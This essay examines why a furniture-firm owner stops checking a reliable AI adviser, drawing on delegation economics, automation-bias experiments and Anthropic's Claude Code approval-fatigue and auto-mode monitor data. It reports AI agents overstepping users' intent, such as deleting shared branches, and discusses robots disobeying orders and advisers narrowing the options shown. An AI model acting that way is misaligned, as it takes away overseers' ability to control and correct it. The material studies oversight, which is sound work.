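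Aghion and Tirole also describe a special case with only two serious options, one worth *B* to her and the other worth nothing. The adviser recommends the right one with probability *α*. She catches a bad recommendation only if she is informed, so her detection rate is *E*. It falls from 74% to 43% to 7% across the first three rows, while her agreement rate rises from 71% to 96% to 99.9%. With the best adviser, an owner who checked exactly as much as she should would still approve 200 recommendations in a row about 86% of the time, so the model predicts a record like the furniture maker's without any mistake about how much to check.

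She still has reason to check advice when the stakes are high. If the stake were a hundred times larger and checking cost the same, she would investigate the best adviser's recommendation with a probability of 89%. A rational owner can therefore approve the varnish recommendation without checking it and still spend a month deciding whether to sell the firm.

She may also rationally follow an adviser whose judgement is worse than hers. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out her own. If a right answer gains her £100, a wrong one loses her £100 and thinking costs £10, she should think for herself only if doing so raises her chance of being right by more than five percentage points.

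### When there is no time to look

The furniture maker usually sees the adviser's recommendation before she investigates, an order that Aghion and Tirole also cover. A proposal now exists whenever she has to choose, so her checking no longer depends on the adviser's chance of being informed. She checks until *g*′(*E*) = *B*(1 − *α*). For the same three advisers, her checking falls to 62%, 29% and 4%.

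Delay strengthens the case for not checking. In another version of the model, a project earns nothing until the boss approves it and becomes obsolete after a fixed time, so every week spent investigating loses a week of profit. If the furniture maker takes two weeks on average to resolve a question, and we ignore interest, she should approve a proposal from an adviser with an *α* of 0.6 without checking when the opportunity lasts less than three weeks. For an *α* of 0.9 the limit is eighteen weeks, and for 0.99 it is nearly four years. So with a very good adviser, she would approve without checking almost anything a business of her size does.

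### Where an AI adviser differs

In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a subordinate works to find good projects because he hopes to get his own way, so the more his boss checks and overrules him, the less effort he makes. The boss therefore gains something by not checking. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run firm always gives its managers slightly too much to supervise, because an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to interfere.

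This half of the argument does not carry over to AI. How often an AI adviser is informed depends on its technology and data, not on whether the furniture maker checks its work, so she gains no extra initiative by leaving it alone. In the model, her only reason to check less is the time it takes.

The same change removes the main reason to give up formal authority. Firms give human managers decision rights partly to motivate them and partly to make the job attractive, and neither reason applies to software. For any given amount of checking, keeping formal authority is worth *Ee*(1 − *α*)*B* more to the principal than giving it up, because it matters only when both parties are informed and disagree. With *B* at £10,000, this is about £1,470 for the weakest adviser, £390 for the middling one and £7 for the best. The value is never negative, so she has no reason to give up formal authority, even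 though she will hardly ever use it. In the model, the adviser gains real authority while the principal keeps formal authority.

Keeping the right to decide can also help the owner in a way these calculations leave out. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the options would lose her money, and the adviser can prove which, an uninformed owner can refuse to approve anything until it rules that option out. Getting evidence this way takes much less effort than investigating for herself, but it works only for evidence she can verify, such as a delivery record, and not for a forecast of what her customers will like next year.

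Their adviser also either knows everything about the options or knows nothing and says so. Real AI systems can be confidently wrong. One could count those mistakes as part of a lower *α*, but then the owner needs to know how low *α* is, and the model assumes that she does. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* points out that this assumption is unrealistic for AI.

Checking is also how she would learn *α*. Suppose she believes *α* is 0.99 and therefore checks 7% of her 200 recommendations, but the true figure is 0.95. About ten of the recommendations will be bad, and unless their results reveal this, there is nearly an even chance that she won't catch any. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a related result by de Véricourt and Gurkan, who showed that people supervising machines may never learn whether the machine is better than they are. So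 the level of checking that is right for each decision, given her belief about *α*, may be too low to show whether that belief is wrong. A principal who thought ahead would check somewhat more than the formula prescribes in order to find out.

The model leaves out three other things, all of which make its advice look better than it is. It treats the effort of checking, *k*, as fixed, although people who stop checking may lose the skill. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this loss and finds that the more reliable the AI is, the larger the share of cases people must handle unaided to stay competent. In that paper's model, a radiology department that wants to preserve unaided reading must read more than nine in ten cases without AI. If the furniture maker's skill fades too, *k* goes up, so she checks less and her skill fades further.

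The model also holds her wishes fixed, so *α* cannot fall because she has changed without the adviser noticing. And it assigns no value to her deciding for herself. This second omission is easy to fix. If choosing for herself were worth an extra tenth of *B*, she would check the best adviser 32% of the time instead of 7%. A fairly mild wish to run her own firm is enough to overturn the result, so someone who finds the original numbers disturbing may just value choosing for themselves that much.

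### Paying other people to check

The furniture maker could hire a manager to read the recommendations for her, but then she would again have to motivate a human, this time because of the AI.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Aghion and Tirole's model to a firm with an AI and an employee. The AI sometimes finds the best option for the firm. When it doesn't, the firm depends on what the employee has found. The better the AI, the less often the employee's work makes a difference, so he does less of it and may, in their phrase, "fall asleep at the wheel".

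As a result, a better AI can make the firm worse off. In one of the paper's examples, the AI has the final say and the employee's effort depends heavily on how much it matters. Suppose his choices are worth 80% of the best option to the firm. With no AI, he works as hard as he can and the firm gets 0.80 of the best payoff. With an AI that succeeds 40% of the time, he works less and the firm gets 0.69. The firm does better than it would with no AI only if the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time. Below that, its owner might rationally turn down the AI, or choose a less reliable one than she could have had. If the employee has the final say, the owner might even prefer an AI with a bias that he dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid relying on it.

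Athey and colleagues also show when this doesn't happen. A better AI always helps if the employee's aims are far enough from the firm's, or if his effort falls only a little as the AI improves. If the AI is nearly perfect, the owner should use it without the employee. The result concerns AI that is good enough for people to put in less effort but not good enough to replace them.

The case for a worse adviser also requires two people. The furniture maker does all the work of checking and gets all the benefit, so in Aghion and Tirole's formula a better adviser always raises her payoff. She has no reason to want a worse one unless she expects to check less next year than she now thinks she should. Then she is in the firm's position, with her future self as the employee.

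Money does not easily solve the employee's problem. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) study a worker who reviews an AI's output. The employer cannot see the worker's effort, so it can pay only for accurate results. But if the AI is wrong with probability *p*, a worker who submits its answers unread is right with probability 1 − *p*, and careful work can earn him more only in the rare cases where the AI fails. If the worker doesn't mind risk and his pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, that minimum rises tenfold. More elaborate rules may slow the growth, but Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment based only on accuracy, the required pay still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero.

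Their theorem extends an earlier result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Bastani and Cachon found that firms facing this cost may delay adopting better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. To address this, Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors and paying a bonus for catching them, so that the reward for effort depends on how many errors the employer plants instead of how many the AI makes.

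### The price of disagreeing

Checking advice is pointless if the principal won't act on what she finds. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyses a person who faces an extra penalty for being wrong after going against a recommendation. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's recommendation to jail him will be in more trouble if he commits a crime than a judge who had no algorithm. The penalty may also be psychological. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and a recommendation can set the point from which they measure a loss.

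Suppose that wrongly jailing someone does 1 unit of harm and wrongly releasing him does 3. A judge who cares only about these harms should release a defendant if the chance of a bad outcome is at most 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Now suppose the algorithm recommends jail, and the judge would personally suffer another 4 units if he released the man and it went badly. His limit falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 4), or 12.5%. This drop is separate from anything he rightly learns about the risk from the recommendation. If he puts the risk at 20% after considering both his own information and the algorithm's, he jails someone he believes he should release.

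McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty for deviating from a recommendation makes people follow recommendations more and never improves their decisions. In some settings, the penalty makes people decide worse than they would with no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation, particularly when its prediction is uncertain.

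Although nobody supervises the furniture maker as an appeal court supervises a judge, her bank or her husband may ask why if she overrules the adviser and loses money. If she loses money by following the adviser, nobody is blamed. The pressure to defer is weakest when her investigation leaves her certain, since she then runs no risk of being wrong. But most business investigations leave only a feeling, such as that the supplier will probably recover by the spring, and she can easily drop it when the adviser disagrees. Aghion and Tirole's model can't capture this pressure because its principal learns either everything or nothing. Adding it would lower the value of checking, so she would check less often.

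### Handing over the decision outright

If a principal almost always approves her adviser's recommendations, she might save time by letting him act without asking. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) finds that a principal does better to let a better-informed agent decide than to ask him for advice, as long as the conflict between their aims is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

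Much of that argument against the furniture maker's 200 signatures depends on strategic behaviour. An agent who wants something slightly different from the principal has a reason to slant his advice, and a principal who knows this discounts what he tells her. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* describes how some of the information is lost as a result. Letting the agent decide avoids that loss. An aligned adviser has no reason to slant its advice, so the owner can ask for it without losing information in this way. Letting the adviser decide would save her only the time it takes to sign.

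When communication works well, it may hardly matter who holds the right to decide. Deimen and Szalay analyse a firm in which one division investigates and honestly reports its conclusions, but not the observations behind them, and another division takes the advice at face value. The outcome is the same as if the second division had delegated the decision to the first. In their words, "the informed party gets its way, regardless of the allocation of formal authority". The furniture firm works much like this, since the same things happen whether or not she signs.

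The economists assume the principal knows how far the agent's aims differ from hers. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* drops that assumption. It finds that trusting an agent with one kind of decision is much less demanding than trusting it with every decision. An imperfectly aligned agent can be worth using if it is sufficiently better informed or has access to better options.

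In one of its examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so without help she always does. Bob gets a clue that rules out one of the two values the box doesn't contain. If he shared her aims exactly, letting him choose would be worth about 2.33 to her. But Bob also has his own taste for or against opening boxes, which is equally likely to add 4 to his payoff from opening one or subtract 3. This lowers the value of his choices to her by 0.42, to about 1.92. The loss is larger than the 0.33 that his clue adds, so she should decide for herself.

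In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can reach five kinds of box, while she can reach only three. The two extra kinds are good, so his average result is 1.9 and hers is about 0.67. She would gain by delegating even if he charged her 1 each time. An AI adviser with access to suppliers on another continent, or to prices that change every minute, could likewise be worth following even if it were no wiser than the furniture maker.

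The paper suggests learning whom to trust by delegating some decisions, keeping others, and comparing the results. It adds that this trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. The furniture maker can use it to choose a varnish but not to decide whether to sell her firm, which she can do only once.

### When the adviser should follow her

So far the question has been when a person should follow a better-informed AI. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) ask when an AI should follow a person who makes mistakes. In their model, a human gives orders to a robot that is trying to get her what she wants. Only she knows her preferences, so the robot has to infer them from her orders. At each step it can obey or do something else.

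A robot that always obeys a person can do no better for her than her own choices. If she is perfectly rational, meaning she always gives the order that serves her best, the robot can't improve on her orders. Milli and colleagues prove that this is the only case in which the best possible robot always obeys. If she sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve her, a robot that infers what she wants can do better by occasionally disobeying. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain for her, but it takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are poorer evidence of it.

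The proof assumes that the robot has the right picture of what she might care about, so it does not show that she should defer to the adviser in every disagreement. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which that assumption failed. When they gave the robot irrelevant considerations, it obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. When they left out considerations that mattered to her, it obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed.

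The furniture workshop is a case of the second kind. Suppose the adviser's picture of the owner includes profit, growth and risk but not the twelve neighbours. If she tells it to keep the workshop open, it will treat the order as a mistake, because nothing it thinks she might want would explain it. The more confident it is in its picture of her, the more politely and thoroughly it will explain why she is wrong. An adviser that knows more than she does about timber prices should press its case when they disagree about those prices. But if her order is surprising given what it thinks she cares about, that is a reason to doubt its picture of her.

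Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. A robot using one standard method of inference should almost always agree with the first order it receives, so if it would disobey early orders, it is probably missing something. In their simulations, the robot obeyed its first ten orders while it ran this test, and kept obeying if it failed. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

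All of this requires the principal to give orders. Once she has sensibly stopped checking advice, she gives hardly any, so her adviser has few chances to discover what is missing from its understanding of her.

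## What habit does to attention and skill

After two years of good recommendations, the furniture maker probably opens each new message and signs without weighing the recommendation. An owner who has lost the habit of checking may not notice when the stakes rise, whereas one who had decided that a check wasn't worth her time could start checking again as soon as they did.

She is likely to stop paying attention before she loses the skill. At first she could still spot a delivery record that belongs to another supplier, but she doesn't read that far. Without practice, she gets worse at reading delivery records, until even looking closely doesn't help much. She could recover her attention in an afternoon, but recovering the skill might take months.

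In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation in industrial plants took away the ordinary work that kept operators skilled enough to step in when something unusual happened. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her "irony of automation" to AI systems that carry out tasks while a person approves their steps, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence that people stop checking is fairly good, and stronger than the evidence that they lose the ability to check.

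### Recruiters with a better AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software job. They decided from a short CV whether each applicant was good enough at maths to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which decisions were right.

He assigned the recruiters at random to work alone or with one of three AI systems, which were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The instructions told each recruiter how accurate her system was, though those with the perfect one read only that it was right in "more than 99%" of cases. After twelve practice applications with feedback, they judged 32 more without it, for a bonus of up to $20 that depended on accuracy. These are the averages for those 32, adjusted for differences between the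 recruiters:

| AI system | Followed its advice | Seconds per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72% |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Always right | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75% system spent 50% longer. These times suggest that the weaker AI made people work harder, which differs slightly from the usual retelling, in which good AI makes recruiters inattentive. Recruiters with the better system put in roughly the usual effort but followed its advice more often.

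Dell'Acqua also claims that the worse AI led to better decisions, but the evidence for this is much weaker. On the yes-or-no measure, the two groups differ by one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The difference reaches borderline significance only on a ten-point scale that also counts the recruiters' confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, partly because the descriptions of the two systems differed in tone as well as in the numbers. He is more optimistic that the result on time and effort would.

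Collins also points out that recruiters with the 85% system scored 74%, so they would have done much better by accepting all its answers. The usual retelling leaves this out. We can roughly estimate from the averages in the table that these recruiters overrode the system about 26 times in every 100 applications. They corrected about 8 of the system's 15 mistakes but replaced about 18 right answers with wrong ones.

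The same arithmetic implies that recruiters with the 75% system caught nearly all of its mistakes. That is unlikely for people who scored 72% on their own, so these splits are only approximate. This uncertainty doesn't apply to the perfect system, because all 15 overrides in every 100 were errors.

The experiment took about an hour, and the recruiters knew from the start how good their system was. The experiment therefore shows more about how people treat an adviser with a good reputation than about how a long run of good advice affects them. The recruiters' accuracy hardly changed between the two halves of the main task.

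### Taking the answer as given

The recruiters had little information to judge by, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people questions they could have answered by thinking. Each participant answered seven short test puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer that comes to mind at once. Some could consult a chatbot beside the question as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one, with a confident explanation, on others.

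In the first experiment, with 359 people, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who had it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of what it told them was false. People who happened to get more false answers were not reliably less confident.

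Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish it from using a tool, such as a calculator, for part of a job while still doing the thinking, and they accept that surrender can be sensible when the system is better. But their evidence is mostly about outcomes, so someone who thought hard, hesitated and was persuaded by a plausible explanation would look the same in the data as someone who pasted the answer in.

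A later experiment tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had got it right. The share of wrong advice that people rejected after consulting the chatbot rose from 20% to 42%. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, this group got 45.5% of the puzzles right, compared with 30.7% for people without the rewards and feedback. That was still worse than the 64.2% the rewarded group got right on the one question each of them had to answer without the chatbot.

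The feedback matters for the furniture maker because she gets so little. A participant who followed a wrong answer found out seconds later. She may not learn for a year that a supplier was a bad choice, and she may never learn that the rejected one would have been better.

Neither experiment lets a habit build up. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments, which come closer. Systems that gave direct answers instead of helping people deliberate were associated with growing reliance over time. People who had come to rely on such a system were less able to notice even obvious errors in its later guidance. The article is a policy argument that gives no sample sizes or error rates, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

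### Approval fatigue

Programmers who use AI agents routinely approve their recommendations. In Claude Code, Anthropic's AI model Claude writes and runs software on the user's computer. By default, it originally needed the user's permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97%.

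Neither figure shows that anyone was careless, since most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. As with Ana and Ben, the detection rate is missing.

Anthropic measured how often people refuse dangerous permission requests by hiring 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automated check that Anthropic had built to replace the permission requests blocked 89% of the same commands.

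Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused just 6 commands that the check would have allowed.

The testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This is the most direct evidence that a run of harmless requests reduces attention within a single sitting. But some of the drop may come from people who click through quickly, since they get through more requests and may have been inattentive from the start.

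Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Claude Code, and it published the test to explain why "auto mode", in which the automated check replaces most of the requests, would become the default for many customers. In the same post, it says that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pieces of code. The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk, so the real detection rate may well be higher than 13.6%.

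Simon Willison, a programmer who has often warned about the security of such tools, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. He notes that the automated check would still have missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that it blocked attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

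Anthropic is more open about the check's limits in its earlier engineering post. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic concedes that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

Those 52 cases are closer to the furniture maker's situation than the planted commands, because they involve an AI that was trying to help. In one of the incidents the company bases its examples on, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old versions of a project), and it began deleting copies on a shared server that the user may have wanted to keep. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and Claude picked the job with the most similar name, though it could have been someone else's.

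The automated check usually detected the danger in the cases it missed, but it mistook a vague instruction, or the user's earlier approval of something similar, for permission to take the dangerous step. Approvals that people give without reading can therefore do harm later if the system counts them as evidence of what those people want.

### The arithmetic of rare mistakes

A reviewer who catches 14% of dangerous commands may be better or worse than no reviewer, depending on how rare the mistakes are and how often the reviewer rejects good advice.

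Suppose an adviser makes 1,000 recommendations and 5 of them are bad. A reviewer who catches 14% of the bad ones prevents 5 × 0.14 = 0.7 mistakes. If she also overturns 1% of the 995 good ones, she causes about 10. Her review makes things worse unless a bad recommendation does, on average, more than 14 times as much harm as overturning a good one.

In general, the answer depends on the three quantities behind the agreement rate: the share of bad recommendations *b*, the detection rate *d* and the share of good ones wrongly rejected *f*. If a bad recommendation that goes through does harm *H*, and a good one that she overturns does harm *h*, her review is worthwhile when

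*bdH* > (1 − *b*)*fh*.

As the adviser improves, *b* and the left side shrink, but the right side hardly changes. Paying closer attention doesn't solve this. A reviewer who caught all 5 bad recommendations but overturned 1% of the 995 good ones would prevent 5 mistakes and cause about 10. She needs to be very sure before she rejects a recommendation. The recruiters with the perfect AI were not that sure when they rejected its advice, and at their rate they would have overturned about 150 of the 995 good recommendations.

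The 1% is an assumption, but real figures may be close to it. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests, and if almost all requests are harmless, they can't be rejecting much more than 3% of the harmless ones. Anthropic's automated check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in the company's own traffic. At that rate, and with its record on the 52 real cases, the check would prevent about 4 mistakes in 1,000 and cause about 4.

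Review can still be worthwhile when missing a mistake does much more harm than a needless refusal. Wrongly blocking a command in Claude Code usually means one retry, while deleting a company's customer records might do thousands of times more harm. The furniture maker pays a little extra if she rejects a good varnish and keeps the old one, but her staff get ill if she accepts one that gives off harmful fumes. Even a 14% chance of catching the harmful varnish could be worth ten needless refusals.

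She can also improve the odds by choosing which recommendations to read. Suppose she reads only the 50 that would be hardest to undo, and these include 3 of the 5 bad ones. With so few to read, she catches two of the three. If she wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones she reads, she overturns about 0.5 good recommendations on average. Her overall approval rate would be 99.7%, which looks like rubber-stamping, but her review would do more good than harm.

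The same numbers help explain how the habit forms. With 5 bad recommendations in 1,000 and a 14% detection rate, a reviewer catches one mistake in about every 1,430 recommendations. The furniture maker receives 100 a year, so she would catch a mistake about once in fourteen years. In that time she would also overturn about fourteen good recommendations. Whenever she found out about one, she would learn that checking makes things worse, so it would not be foolish of her to stop.

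### When the skill goes too

So far the owner could still catch mistakes if she looked. The study people cite most often as evidence that this ability itself fades is about colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors judge their own performance partly by how often they find one. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) observed several centres that had introduced AI to help with the search. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that the detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

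Shaw and Nave cite this as a case of "deskilling". Gan and Gan are rightly more careful. Nobody assigned the examinations at random, so the patients whom doctors examined without AI after it arrived may have differed from those they examined before. If doctors used the AI for the patients who worried them most, the rest would have had fewer adenomas to find. Doctors used to a screen that marks suspicious spots may also have searched less thoroughly without the marks, even if they could recognise an adenoma as well as ever. That would be a loss of attention rather than skill, and it would need a different remedy.

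Pilots have been studied for longer. In simulator research described by Gan and Gan, Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots used to cockpit automation had kept their hand-flying skills better than the mental skills needed to fly by hand. Haslbeck and Hoermann studied 126 airline pilots and found that recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew an approach by hand. In 2013 the American aviation regulator, citing an increase in handling errors, encouraged airlines to let their pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator lacked a good way to tell how often pilots did so.

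In studies of other skills, too, people who stop practising lose cognitive skills and skills that depend on accuracy faster than physical ones. By that pattern, the furniture maker would forget how to read a supplier's accounts before she forgot how to plane a board. Her twenty years of running the firm would protect her less than she might expect if she hadn't read any accounts herself for the last two.

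She could lose skill without being lazy or overconfident. Gan and Gan model an organisation that knows its staff will lose skill without practice and decides how much practice to pay for. The staff check work for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes breaks down. A better checker makes extra human skill less useful while the checker is running, so the organisation sensibly pays for less practice.

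In one illustration, staff with the best checker detect 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for staff with the weakest. When the checker first fails, staff with the best one detect only 21.5%, compared with 75.0% for staff with the weakest. The organisation with the best checker has kept no routine practice. It starts retraining immediately but needs ten periods to reduce the gap to six percentage points. It still prefers the better checker because its expected costs are lower overall.

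Another drawback of retraining in an emergency is that it takes time to work. If people lose 10% of their ability each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, an organisation must start with about 37% more ability than the minimum it needs. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real firm. The result also depends on human skill being of some use while the checker works. If people mattered only when the checker broke down, a better checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable.

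A furniture firm's AI adviser is unlikely to break down in this way. The equivalent for the firm's owner would be a question the adviser doesn't handle well, such as whether to sell the firm, or a case where it has misunderstood what she wants. She would have to notice the problem herself, with whatever skill she had left.

Mitchell and colleagues add that tired approvals can become training data, because companies train many AI systems partly on people's reactions to them. If a system earns approval for plans that are easy to skim and confidently worded, training will push it towards more plans like that, which people will scrutinise even less. An adviser that deliberately exploited this would not be aligned, but an aligned adviser can make a related mistake honestly if it treats every signature as evidence of what the signer wants. After she has signed 200 profitable plans without comment,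 it may be very sure that she puts profit before her neighbours.

Their paper argues for a position and does not report an experiment. It draws on decades of automation research, programmers' accounts of how dull it is to supervise AI, and early studies of people writing and coding with AI. One of those studies found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence is reasonable support for the claim that unused skills fade, but weaker support for the claim that supervising AI makes them fade, since the essay writers were not supervising anything.

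Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an AI agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while they are under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the systems change. Both replies apply better to programming agents than to a furniture firm whose owner gets two recommendations a week and could spend an evening on each. She doesn't, because an evening spent on each of the last 200 would have been wasted.

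Some people may never develop the skill. If the owner's daughter takes over the firm and has only ever run it with the adviser, she has no earlier skill to lose. Mitchell and colleagues are especially worried about such learners. Gan and Gan mention an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which AI help affected how well people learned a new programming tool, depending on how they used the help. The daughter might learn a great deal from the adviser if she asked it to explain its reasons and tried to predict its answers, but she would learn very little if she only signed off on its advice.

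### People who go on objecting

Not everyone routinely defers to AI. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never. Across the three experiments, the chatbot's wrong answers had less effect on people who scored higher on a reasoning test or who enjoyed effortful thinking, and more effect on people with greater trust in AI.

In Dell'Acqua's study, experienced recruiters also departed from the AI's advice more often, as did those who had already used AI advice in recruiting. This suggests that people don't simply become more obedient to AI the longer they work with it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the recruiters rated their own experience, and those who had kept using AI may have differed from the rest to begin with.

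The experienced recruiters' independence helped only when the advice was poor. With the 75% system, they gained about three percentage points over working alone, while inexperienced recruiters gained almost nothing. With the perfect system, the inexperienced gained about 17 points and the experienced only 11, because they kept overriding correct advice. An expert who resists AI advice keeps more real authority over the result, but the applicants may be worse off.

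People may also resist an AI more than they would a person. Spatola found that human expertise still influenced people's judgements more than algorithmic expertise did. If that holds generally, the furniture maker might have deferred even more readily to a human consultant with the same record, and the adviser's being right would explain her 200 signatures better than its being an AI.

A more hopeful reading is that people who work with AI a lot supervise it differently, not less. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of Claude's plans. Users may have no opinion on whether a single command should run, but a plan lets them judge whether Claude is about to do what they want. Someone who rejects four plans in ten and approves nearly all the commands that carry out the rest can reasonably be said to decide what happens.

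The difference in rejection rates doesn't show that users reject the right plans or that they chose sensibly what to stop watching. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and Anthropic judged many of those rules broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests switched off. Unlike someone who exempts a few harmless commands, a person who switches off all requests has mostly decided to stop being asked rather than decided where her attention should go.

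Governments that rely on human review have reason to worry about which of these they are getting. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Ben Green's survey of 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can make a flawed system look legitimate. The paper separates two things that people contribute: knowing what to want, and being able to check the output. Only checking is clearly a skill that fades without practice. On that view, the user who rejects plans is relying on knowing what to want, which is less likely to fade.

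### Advice that is nearly always right

Most of these studies used AI that was often wrong. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave false answers about half the time, and the weaker of Dell'Acqua's systems was wrong about a quarter of the time. The furniture maker's adviser has not been wrong in 200 recommendations.

Her detection rate is probably lower than theirs. Shaw and Nave's participants had several chances in a few minutes to discover that the chatbot could be wrong, and most of those who consulted it still followed its wrong answers. She has had no such chance in two years. The drop among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5% over one session, also suggests that a long run of harmless requests makes the next dangerous one harder to notice. This is a long extrapolation, though, because she is deciding about her own money and gets two recommendations a week instead of fifty in a sitting.

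The studies support a much weaker conclusion about how well her firm will do. Bad advice hurt Shaw and Nave's participants because they got so much of it. If only 5 recommendations in 1,000 are bad, missing all of them may hurt her firm less than a year of badly chosen objections would. Dell'Acqua's perfect system is the closest match to her adviser, and the recruiters who used it followed it too little. Someone who cares only about results could read all of this evidence as a case for signing.

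The evidence is more troubling on the question of who decides, because the testers' approvals of harmless requests barely predicted which of them would refuse a dangerous one.

The experiments also did not test mistakes about what a person wants, since the puzzles and the applicants' maths scores had right answers that an AI could know better than the person. The furniture maker may notice that a recommendation to close her neighbours' workshop goes against what she wants, even if she would miss a false delivery record. Claude Code's users similarly reject plans far more often than commands. But those users stay in practice by rejecting plans every day, so their 39% rejection rate for plans does not show what they would do after two years of plans they liked.

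## How principals lose track of their options and their aims

People probably lose their sense of what they want more slowly than their ability to check facts. But the furniture maker can use her wishes to judge only the plans she sees and understands. Her adviser chooses which plans to show her and describes them in its own terms, and after some years she may come to think in those terms too. This can happen even if the adviser makes no factual mistakes.

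### A shortlist of three plans

Suppose she asks how to shorten customers' wait for an order. The adviser works out four plans and scores each out of ten for speed and for staff welfare. It believes she cares more about speed, so it weights speed at 0.7 and welfare at 0.3. In fact she cares about them equally.

| Plan | Speed | Staff welfare | Total with the adviser's weights | Total with her weights |
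|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| C | 8.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

With the adviser's weights, plan A scores 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2 and plan D comes last, so the adviser shows her only A, B and C. With her own weights, those three tie and D scores higher than all of them. She sees no reason to prefer one of the three, so she signs the one the adviser recommends.

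The scores are accurate, and she could have refused all three plans. She would find no error in them, however carefully she checked. The detection rate doesn't measure this kind of failure, because it counts only the bad recommendations that a person sees. To catch it, she would have to think of D herself or ask whether another plan would be kinder to her staff.

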